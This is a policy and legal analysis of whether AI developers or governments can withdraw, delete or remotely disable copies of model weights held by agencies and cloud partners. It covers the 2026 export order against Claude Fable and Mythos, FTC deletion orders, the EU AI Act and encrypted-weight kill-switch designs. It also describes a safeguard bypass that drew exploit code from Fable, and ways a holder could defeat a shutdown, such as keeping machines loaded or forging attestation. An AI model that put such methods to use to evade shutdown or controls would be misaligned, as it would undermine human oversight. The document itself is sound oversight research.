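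The court made that ruling in a dispute over TETRA, a program for linking medical databases. The Defense Department licensed it from the company 4DD in 2013 on terms that allowed one backup copy, but the department's contractor made thousands of copies. TETRA could detect copying, but turning on that feature would have created security risks on government networks, so 4DD had to trust the department to monitor itself. Anthropic is in much the same position with Claude on classified systems.

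The Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) recounts that after 4DD complained, the two sides negotiated a payment for the extra copies. During the negotiations, a government official ordered the deletion of every copy at a test centre. The government did not acknowledge those copies in the negotiations. The trial judge later imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions for destroyed evidence.

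4DD asked for more than $5 billion, and the judge awarded $12.7 million. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit set aside part of that award. It ruled, among other things, that the government does not have to pay the enhanced damages that a company might owe for deliberate infringement. 4DD has asked the full court to reconsider (Lyskawa, 2026, *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award*).

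4DD's case shows a difficulty for a developer that wants its weights deleted. An agency can erase many copies once an official orders it, but if the agency expects a lawsuit, it must keep them as evidence. A developer more concerned about the danger of those copies than about compensation might do better to give up its claim in exchange for a supervised deletion. Section 1498(b) lets agency heads settle copyright claims before anyone sues.

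### Rules that favour keeping a copy

A federal agency may destroy records covered by the Federal Records Act only under a schedule that the head of the National Archives has approved. The Act covers recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in its work and that is worth preserving, either as evidence of what the agency did or for the information itself.

A commercial model that an agency only uses is probably not a record, just as a copy of a word processor isn't. The prompts and answers are much more likely to be records. A version that the agency has trained on its own files falls between the two, and an official who wanted to explain a past decision might need the exact model used in making it. A cautious records officer could delay a deletion while lawyers decided whether the model was a record.

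Procurement rules also give the government rights in software, depending on who paid to develop it. Agencies normally buy commercial software under the supplier's standard licence, so a return-or-destroy clause in that licence can bind them. But under the Pentagon's long-standing rules for non-commercial software, the government gets unlimited rights in programs developed entirely at its expense, and those rights do not expire. If the Pentagon paid for a special military version of a model and a court treated the weights as software, the developer might have no right to have that version deleted.

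The Pentagon's policy on how it may use AI makes a safety recall harder to negotiate. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, as Judge Lin recounts in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The provision concerns what the military does with a model, so a developer could accept it and still require deletion when the contract ends. But Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon, and he would probably have seen a right to recall the model before the contract ends as a veto.

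### The GSA's contract clause

In March 2026 GSA proposed a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for agencies' contracts to buy AI. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use the AI system for the length of the contract and "for any lawful Government purpose". A developer that had granted such a licence could not revoke it after discovering that the model was dangerous.

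The March draft put a duty to delete on the supplier but did not require the government to erase anything. When the contract ended, the supplier would have to erase the government's data and any model customised for the government, including backups, and certify the deletion in writing. The government would own the customised models, and the supplier would still own the base model.

After industry objections, GSA issued a narrower draft in June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the licence was still irrevocable but now covered only the work defined in the contract or order. The final version took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, does not list the licence among the changes, so the June wording probably survived.

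The final clause lets the government suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failures, the supplier may have to pay removal costs of up to 25% of the order's value. The clause also overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's own agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer could therefore lose a recall right in its standard terms if that right conflicted with an irrevocable licence.

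The clause matters less for deletion than its wording suggests, because most agencies that buy through GSA use models over the cloud and have no weights to erase, and the licence lasts no longer than the work. The clause is also a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and GSA plans to write a formal rule after taking more comments.

### Could the government compel supply?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 was one of the laws Hegseth mentioned when he threatened Anthropic in February 2026. The Act lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Most of these powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

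The case for using the Act on a model is fairly simple. The Act covers services as well as goods, and Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the military. Ordering a company to keep selling something it already sells, on its usual terms, is close to what the Act has always allowed.

But Hegseth wanted Claude without Anthropic's two remaining restrictions. The regulations under the Act let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have answered that Anthropic had already relaxed the policy for the Pentagon, so the terms were negotiable.

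An order forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been harder to justify, because the result would be a new product. Anthropic would probably also have argued that the order violated its right to free speech.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead of using the Act, so no court had to decide the question. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since using the Act would have meant that the company was essential to national security.

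If the government already had a copy on its own disks, it could keep running the model without using the Act. The Act would matter more if a cloud company held the copy. The president could order AWS to keep serving a model that Anthropic wanted deleted, and the Act protects companies from liability for damages when they comply with such an order. Anthropic would then have little chance of recovering money from AWS, however clear their contract was.

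### When governments do remove software

Governments quickly remove products that they think threaten them. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to start removing software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, within 90 days. In February 2023 the White House gave agencies 30 days to take TikTok off government devices. A developer that wanted its model deleted should therefore explain how the model endangers the agency itself, for example by leaking secrets or sabotaging code. An agency that believed this would have its own reasons to delete the model and would not need a court order.

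Security rules also help. Agencies must wipe or destroy storage before it leaves their control, and the National Security Agency's standard for solid-state drives requires grinding them into particles about two millimetres across, from which nobody could recover a model. But the rule applies when a drive leaves service, which may be years after the developer asked for deletion, and by then the agency may have copied the model to a new drive.

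Courts can also issue orders against agencies on grounds other than contract or copyright. Congress has waived the government's immunity from lawsuits that challenge unlawful official action and seek something other than money. That waiver helped Anthropic win its California case against the Pentagon on free speech and other grounds.

To get a model deleted, a developer would have to identify a law that the agency broke by keeping it. A breach of contract would not be enough, because contract claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The developer would have a better chance if the agency kept the weights to punish the developer, or if Congress had ordered agencies to destroy that particular model.

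### The British rule

The result is similar in Britain, though the law is different. A developer can sue the government for breach of contract in the ordinary courts, but section 21 of the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 bars injunctions against the Crown in such cases. The judge can instead declare the parties' rights and award damages. If the Ministry of Defence kept a model after its licence expired, the court could declare that the ministry had to erase it but could not order the ministry to do so.

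As in the US, the position changes if the developer claims that officials acted unlawfully. British judges can then issue injunctions against ministers, and in *M v Home Office* (1993) the country's highest court upheld a finding that the home secretary was in contempt for disobeying one. A British developer whose only claim was breach of contract would still have to rely on ministers to respect the declaration. They would probably do so for an old model, but they might ask Parliament to change the law before giving up one that the armed forces needed.

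## Can public authorities order partners' copies withdrawn or destroyed?

A public authority can act against a company even if the company has not breached a contract with the developer. In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic and its cloud partners to withdraw two Claude models within hours. Destruction is harder to order. US authorities have made companies delete models built on misused personal data, but no US law clearly lets them order deletion on the grounds that a model is too dangerous to keep. EU law comes closer to allowing this, though its strongest power covers AI systems sold in Europe, not models themselves.

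### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring the company to obtain a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any country or foreign person (News Times, 2026). Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Anthropic's US offices as well as a customer in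 Paris.

Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic disabled them for everyone because, it explained on 30 June, it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the shutdown on the evening of the order and called it "recalling a commercial model", although Anthropic did not take back or erase any files. The licence requirement applied to future transfers, so a copy of the weights already in a foreign data centre could apparently stay there.

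The Commerce Department can immediately and privately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed this particular letter and did not need to.

The order's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees the model's answers but never its weights. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

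The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the weights themselves "the cleanest fit" for export controls (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). If he is right, the government would have a stronger legal basis for stopping a developer from sending weights to a partner's data centre abroad. Blocking such transfers would prevent new copies but would not remove any the partner already had.

### Amazon's part in the order

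The complaint that prompted the order reportedly came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also resells its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon contacted officials on the evening of 11 June about a way to get round the model's safeguards, and that at least five other companies called. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who raised concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Jassy spoke to the Treasury secretary. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its views on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private.

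Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested several less capable models and found they could do the same. The administration objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and the company refused.

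Amazon also had commercial interests on both sides. It profits when Anthropic does well, but it also sells rival models through Bedrock (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Whatever its motives, Amazon held a copy of Fable and wanted the government to act against the model, while Anthropic wanted to keep selling it. Amazon could presumably have stopped offering Fable on Bedrock by itself, but Anthropic and the other clouds would have kept offering it.

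### How fast each cloud cut access

The times below are Eastern Time on 12 June.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials telephone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 8:00 pm | A user who had been working with the model at five finds it offline |
| 9:26 pm | AWS posts a notice about both models on its status page |
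| About 10:00 pm | Users have lost access to Fable, according to Axios |

Some reports say the order itself gave Anthropic 90 minutes, but Axios's more detailed account places that demand in a phone call more than four hours before the letter. The user who found the model offline at eight was Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026). Different services may have gone offline at different times, which would explain why his account differs from Axios's.

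AWS said in a notice, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. The notice appeared about four hours after the letter reached Anthropic. AWS did not say exactly when requests to Bedrock began to fail.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable the same day in all versions of its coding assistant, Copilot. This is weaker evidence about who held the weights, because Anthropic may have been running the model itself. GitHub (2026) had told customers that Anthropic would keep their prompts for up to 30 days to run its safety checks.

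Google Cloud and Microsoft's model catalogue, Foundry, must also have cut access, since Anthropic promised on 30 June to restore it on both. Neither appears to have published when it did so.

Lutnick addressed his letter only to Anthropic. AWS acted because Anthropic asked it to, but it also had a legal reason to agree. A company that knowingly helps another break export rules breaks them itself. The government needed only one letter because Anthropic knew which companies were selling its models, and those companies did what it asked.

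### Which government users lost access?

Whether US agencies lost access depended on the model they used. Parts of the National Security Agency lost Mythos 5 but may have been able to keep using earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Breaking Defense likewise reported that the shutdown probably did not affect the NSA's copy of Mythos Preview, a version from April. The US cyberdefence agency CISA had gained full access to Mythos Preview only about a week before 17 June, when DiMolfetta (2026) reported it in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

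Private companies could keep the older model too. The technology company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had it, but Anthropic told the EU's cybersecurity agency, which it had invited to join Glasswing, that the agency would not get access after all (Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg).

The order restricted foreigners, and few NSA analysts can have been foreign, so the analysts presumably lost Mythos 5 because Anthropic switched it off for everyone. If so, they were using a service that Anthropic or a cloud company ran, not a copy on the agency's own isolated network. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not shut down the Claude models that the Pentagon had deployed on such networks, so a similar order would have stopped those copies only if the Pentagon had acted itself.

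### Nineteen days without access

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Since Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, the government was controlling who could use much the same weights and with what safeguards.

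Anthropic then trained a new safety filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was back worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on AWS the same day.

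At least one complete copy of the weights must therefore have survived, because nobody could have retrained the model in 19 days and got the same weights. AWS most likely stopped accepting requests and left its copy where it was, since nothing in the order gave it a reason to erase the files. But it could have erased them in June and received them again from Anthropic at the end of the month, because a few terabytes do not take long to send.

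The conditions for withdrawal were unusually good. The largest reseller had complained about the model, and customers could immediately switch to other Claude models. No customer had Fable in its own building through an AWS AI Factory, because AWS did not offer Claude through AI Factories until December. An authority that wanted the weights deleted would have needed a different order and would have had to check that each company obeyed it. Outsiders could not have checked this by sending test requests.

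### When the Federal Trade Commission orders deletion

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has more experience than any other US agency in ordering companies to delete models. It reasons that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use, and that a company that deleted only the data would still have a model trained on it.

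In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the Facebook data it had misused, along with any algorithms derived from it. The company had already collapsed. Three later orders involved businesses that were still operating, and each company agreed to its terms in a settlement:

| Company | Year of settlement | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete | Did the order reach third parties' copies? |
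|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2021 | Using people's photos for face recognition without proper consent, and keeping photos after they closed their accounts | The photos concerned, and models developed with users' photos | No |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its app company Kurbo | 2022 | Collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent | The children's data, and models developed with it | No |
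| Rite Aid | 2023 | Running a face recognition system that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images, and algorithms developed with them | Yes, indirectly |

Everalbum is the most relevant of the three for a frontier developer, because it had gone from running a photo app to selling face recognition to other businesses under the name Paravision. The order required Everalbum to delete its own models and confirm under oath that it had done so, but not to recover anything its customers might already have.

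The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete its own material and direct third parties to delete theirs. Of the three orders, only this one dealt with copies held elsewhere, and it placed the duty on Rite Aid. The other companies were not parties to the settlement, so if one had refused, Rite Aid would have had to rely on its contract with that company, or the FTC would have had to bring another case.

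FTC orders also bind a company's agents and anyone who knowingly helps it disobey. That probably includes a compute supplier storing files for the company, but is much less likely to include an independent licensee. If the FTC ordered OpenAI to delete a model and to tell Microsoft to do the same, Microsoft could answer that it had its own licence through 2032 and had done nothing wrong. The FTC could avoid this objection by naming Microsoft in the case, but it would then have to show that Microsoft had broken the law too.

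The FTC could not easily order a model deleted just because it was dangerous. Everalbum and WW had misused data. In Rite Aid's case, the FTC objected to the harm the system did to shoppers as well as to how the company handled their images. A practice is legally unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC might argue that selling access to a model that helps people build weapons meets that test. It would be harder to argue that keeping an unused copy on a disk is a business practice that injures consumers, even though someone could steal the copy.

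### Destruction under copyright law

A copyright owner can ask a US court to have infringing material destroyed. Under Section 503 of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 503), the court can impound the disputed copies while a lawsuit is under way. In its final judgment, it can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the "plates, molds, matrices" and other articles that could be used to make more. The wording is broader than the printing equipment and film negatives Congress had in mind.

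*The New York Times* relied on this section when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, asking the court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models, and all training sets, that incorporate its work. The newspaper's copyright is in its articles, so it doesn't matter whether the weights themselves are protected by copyright. That question would be a difficulty for a developer suing a partner.

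The newspaper would first have to win its case, and OpenAI argues that training on published articles is fair use, which copyright law permits. The newspaper would then have to persuade the judge that a model is a copy of its articles or a means of reproducing them. Its best evidence is that ChatGPT has produced long passages of its journalism nearly word for word. European courts disagreed about a similar question in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, while a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

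Even then, a judge would not have to order destruction. The judge could instead award damages or make OpenAI filter the model's answers, and would probably hesitate to destroy a product that hundreds of millions of people use just because part of its training data was infringing. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, it promised to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy any Claude model.

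The New York Times case and other suits by authors and publishers were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). No court has ordered OpenAI or Microsoft to destroy a model in the Times case.

If the newspaper won such an order, it would cover Microsoft's copies as well as OpenAI's, because the newspaper sued both companies. But OpenAI can now sell its models through other clouds, and a cloud company outside the lawsuit could argue that the judgment did not bind it. The order could not cover OpenAI's model at Los Alamos, because a copyright owner can get only money from the US government.

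The remedy would also take a long time and might cover the wrong models. Nearly three years after the suit began, OpenAI has replaced the models it was selling at the time. A judge deciding under section 503 would consider what a model was trained on, so a destruction order could cover a harmless model trained on stolen books but would not cover a dangerous one trained entirely on licensed text.

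### Whom do recall and shutdown laws bind?

Some newer laws deal with the model's risks directly. They differ in whether they bind the developer, the holder or both:

| Law | Status | Who has the duty | Power over a reselling cloud's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93, on general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | The developer | Indirect: the developer must withdraw or recall the model |
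| EU AI Act and EU product safety rules, on AI systems | In force, with some duties delayed | The developer, sellers and business users | Direct, if the cloud offers the system in the EU |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer, and compute suppliers for their customers' models | Probably none |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer | None |

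#### The EU's two routes

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system returned to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Act does not define the terms separately for models, but the Commission would presumably read them the same way. Neither definition mentions erasing files, so a developer could comply with a recall by having every partner switch the model off.

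The duty under Article 93 falls on the provider, which is normally the developer. If the Commission told Anthropic to recall a Claude model, Anthropic would have to get AWS and Google to stop serving it in Europe, much as it did worldwide in June. A partner can become a provider by changing a model enough. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than most fine-tuning needs. Microsoft might one day reach that threshold with a version of an OpenAI model, and the Commission could then apply Article 93 to Microsoft directly.

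The second route covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. National authorities can act against any operator of a system, including a company that only distributes it or uses it in its business. The AI Act also applies the EU's general market surveillance rules, in Regulation 2019/1020, to these systems. Possible corrective measures under those rules include "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable", and a serious danger to users' health or safety can be enough to trigger such measures.

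This is probably the closest that current law comes to letting a public authority have a holder's copy destroyed because it is dangerous. But it was written with toys and machinery in mind, and nobody seems to have tried it on a frontier model. A cloud company could argue that the product was the chatbot and that the weights, which it also used in other products, were only a component. It could also choose to make the system inoperable and keep the files. A European authority could not easily reach a copy in Virginia that served only Americans. The AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not help with an armed force's copy either.

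#### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Under the bill, a developer could not have begun training a very large model without being able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and, where the developer controlled them, the model and any versions derived from it.

The drafters had good reason for that limit, because without it a company such as Meta could never have published weights. It could not have switched off copies that strangers had downloaded. But the limit would also have left out most copies that business partners run. Anthropic, for instance, has no access to Bedrock's copies. It could have argued that it controlled them through its contract with AWS, but it would then have been promising a shutdown that only AWS could perform.

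The bill would also have required a company renting out enough machines to train such a model to be able to shut down any resources its customer was using to train or run models. That would have covered CoreWeave's machines while OpenAI was running its own models on them. Neither this duty nor the developer's would have covered a reselling cloud, because the developer didn't control the cloud's copies and the cloud was running them for itself, not for a customer who controlled them.

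California's SB 1047 would have given the kill switch to a model's developer or compute supplier, although TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes the bill as an attempt to legislate one that governments could use. The state's attorney general could have sued a company that broke the law, and a court could then have issued an injunction. A shutdown meant only that the model stopped operating, and the bill did not require anyone to erase the weights.

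#### State laws since the veto

California replaced the shutdown duty with transparency requirements. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The plan must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft. A developer that sends such weights to a compute supplier should therefore explain how it protects them there, but SB 53 doesn't require the supplier to do the same.

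New York's RAISE Act has a similar structure and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could ask a developer for a list of every company that has its weights, but such a law would not give the auditor the right to search those companies' disks.

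These laws apply to a cloud company only for models it develops itself. Amazon may have to publish a safety plan for its own frontier models, but SB 53 does not require it to stop running Claude or delete its copy. Even if a developer reported a dangerous model to California, SB 53 would not let the state order anyone to withdraw it.

A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would bring shutdown duties back. Representative Ted Lieu of California co-introduced the bill, which would require technology companies to build a means of shutdown into their AI systems, according to *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece opposing it. The bill has not become law. To cover partners' copies, Congress would have to avoid the gap in SB 1047 by placing the duty on whoever runs the model as well as on its developer. It would need a separate requirement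 to have the weights destroyed.

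## Can technical measures disable a distant copy or prove it was deleted?

A developer that cannot delete a partner's copy may still be able to make it useless. If it encrypts the weights before delivery and keeps control of the key, it can later withhold the key so that the partner's machines can no longer load the model. The developer needs neither a court nor the partner's consent, but this works only if it has not already handed over readable files. Proving that a partner has no copy left is much harder.

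### How a developer could keep the key

Encryption protects files on a disk, but a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, says that methods for computing on data without decrypting it are not yet practical for AI models. Its design instead uses confidential computing, which protects part of a machine's memory even from the machine's administrators. The same hardware provides attestation, a signed record of the software that the machine is running.

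A developer could combine these tools as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the files to the partner, who can store them and back them up like any others.
2. The partner starts a small loading program in the protected memory.
3. A security chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it.
4. The loading program sends the signed record to a key service, along with a temporary public key that it has just created.
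5. The key service compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key, so that only that loading program can use it.
6. The loading program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory, and the model starts.
7. When the developer wants the copy disabled, it tells the key service to stop releasing the key.

If the partner altered the loading program to save a readable copy, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not release the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed their system to prevent theft, but step 7 would make it a remote kill switch, a way to disable a model on someone else's machines.

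Destroying the key would disable even backups the partner had forgotten, which is the nearest thing to deleting a copy from a distance. A developer with several partners would want a different key for each, so that it could cut one off without affecting the others or its own archive.

The key service does not have to belong to the developer. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* of a similar design, the partner's machines can run the model but cannot read it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* has the developer write the rules for releasing the key and a "key-release authority" apply them. If that authority were a separate company, the developer would need its cooperation to disable a copy.

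### Who has the keys in Anthropic's and AWS's designs?

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes Anthropic's own version. Anthropic would run most of its software outside the protected area, where engineers could change it freely, and only a small loader would handle readable weights. The loader would accept only programs that several engineers had reviewed. Anthropic writes that the decision about which machines to trust "ultimately rests on the keyserver".

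Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to put the key service, and the choice affects how easily the developer could disable a copy:

- **In the developer's account on the partner's cloud.** This is the most convenient option, but anyone who took over that account could give themselves the right to decrypt the weights by editing one policy. The paper also treats the cloud company itself as something an attacker might compromise.
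- **On a machine that belongs to the developer.** The partner cannot change the rules there, so this is the best place for a kill switch. The developer has to build the service securely and protect its connection to the partner's machines.
- **Inside the protected memory on the partner's machines.** The key never leaves that memory, which makes it very hard to steal. In the paper's reading, RAND's two highest security levels for weights effectively require this option.

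The option that protects best against thieves is therefore a poor one for disabling a copy. If the partner's machines already have everything they need to decrypt the model, the developer has nothing to withhold. Software that also needed the developer's regular permission to run would get around this, but it would bring back the outside connection that the design avoids.

Anthropic described this as early research and said it was too soon to predict what it would build. It does not appear to have announced that any partner runs Claude this way.

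AWS has built the isolation on a large scale. Every machine in its main rental service runs on Nitro (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*), the hardware and software that handles networking and security on AWS's servers. AWS launched Nitro v7 on 1 December 2026, and its chief executive presented it mainly as an improvement in speed, with up to 1.6 terabits per second of bandwidth (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). A day later, Amazon said Nitro v7 provides "Zero Operator Access" for the AI chips in customers' buildings, meaning that nobody who operates the machines can see what the chips are processing.

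In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, AWS engineer Wilson (2026) writes that the security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design in 2023 and agreed with AWS's claims. In 2026 AWS added a new isolation program with 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof that one customer's virtual machine cannot get information from another's. The review and the proof are stronger support than most cloud companies offer, but the review came before Nitro v7, and the proof does not cover the hardware the program runs on.

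Isolation also does not determine who can decrypt the weights. In 2024, AWS said its goals included hiding model weights from the infrastructure's operator (AWSInsider, 2024). Its attestation service, which it made available for machines with AI chips (AWS, 2025), lets a customer check what software a machine is running. But in Bedrock, the AWS team that runs the accounts is in the customer's position, and it may well have the keys too.

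Little has been published about who controls the keys to Claude's weights, and the evidence conflicts. Amazon states that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic", and those requirements might include a key service that Anthropic runs. But developers cannot enter the Bedrock accounts, which suggests that AWS can start a model without asking them. The second reading is simpler and probably right for Bedrock in the cloud. Anthropic had more reason to insist on keeping the keys for AI Factories, where the machines are in a customer's building.

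| Design | Who decides which software may have the key | Who has the key | Could the developer disable a copy alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 research design | Whoever runs the key service, presumably Anthropic | Depends on where the key service is | Yes, if Anthropic runs the key service on its own machines |
| NVIDIA's design | The developer writes the rules | The key-release authority | Only if it controls that authority |
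| Claude on Nitro v7 | Not public | Not public | Not known |

### How a partner could keep a model running

Refusing to release a key stops a machine from loading the model, but it does not affect a machine that has already loaded it. That machine has the key and the decrypted weights in memory, and it could keep answering questions for months if nobody restarted it. A partner that expected the developer to withhold the key could therefore keep using the model by leaving its machines on.

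The developer could prevent this by making each key expire. For example, the loading program might have to renew its key every 24 hours and erase the weights from memory if the renewal failed. If the developer stopped renewals at noon on Monday, the last copy would stop working by noon on Tuesday. Anthropic mentions another possible safeguard: requiring a signature from a safety classifier (a program that screens requests for danger) before the model runs. If the developer ran that classifier itself, it could stop the model almost at once.

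A partner may also have a readable copy from before the developer adopted encryption. OpenAI gave Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 in 2020, before NVIDIA's AI chips supported confidential computing, so Microsoft could almost certainly read it. Encrypting later models would not make that copy unreadable. The developer usually has readable files too, because most training takes place outside protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying these files after encryption, and they warn that insecure backups can defeat the whole scheme. A partner that fine-tunes the model also creates new weights, which the developer cannot control unless the fine-tuning takes place in protected memory too.

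All of this depends on the company that makes the hardware. The key service trusts a signature from a chip, so anyone who extracted the chip's signing key could forge the record and obtain the weights. NVIDIA says its design does not cover physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated a physical attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap a server's memory and extract signing keys from recent Intel processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud company or an on-premises customer has but a remote thief does not.

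Using an outside company to check the signatures helps only partly. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that one of Cohere's products uses a checking service from Intel, so a customer has to trust both companies. AWS designs Nitro, signs the records and also holds the copies of Claude. It has strong reasons not to forge a record, since its other customers rely on them too. But if Anthropic ever had a dispute with AWS over a model, Anthropic's technical assurance would still come from AWS.

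### Isolated sites and keys that expire

Machines at an air-gapped site cannot contact a key service, so the usual solution is a time-limited key. A courier brings a file that lets the model run until a certain date, and if no replacement arrives by then, the loading program stops. Businesses have long used expiring licence files this way for ordinary software.

The developer has to choose how long each key lasts. If it delivers each new key just as the old one expires, the choice works out as follows:

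| Length of each key | Deliveries a year | Average time the model keeps running after the developer stops deliveries | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52 | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 12 | 15 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 45 days | 90 days |
| 1 year | 1 | 6 months | 1 year |

Keys that expire sooner are more useful in an emergency but harder to manage. Few customers would want a courier to bring a new key every week, but a key that lasts a year is of little use against a dangerous model. The loading program also needs a clock that the customer cannot turn back, but on many machines the administrator sets the time. No frontier developer appears to have announced that it uses expiring keys.

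A bank might accept 90-day keys, particularly with a generous grace period, but a military customer would have good reason to refuse them. A ship at sea or a base under attack might not receive its next key, and an enemy that learned of the arrangement could try to intercept the courier. The military would also worry that the developer might withhold a key. Emil Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during combat, and with time-limited keys it could have done so by not sending the next one.

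Anthropic won its California case partly because Judge Lin found that the company had no way to shut down a deployed model. A developer that insisted on expiring keys would give up that defence and might lose the contract to a competitor that didn't require them. Verdict's *AWS introduces AI Factories for on-premises AI infrastructure* reports that AWS intends AI Factories for government work at every classification level, so AWS can expect buyers to ask who could switch the models off.

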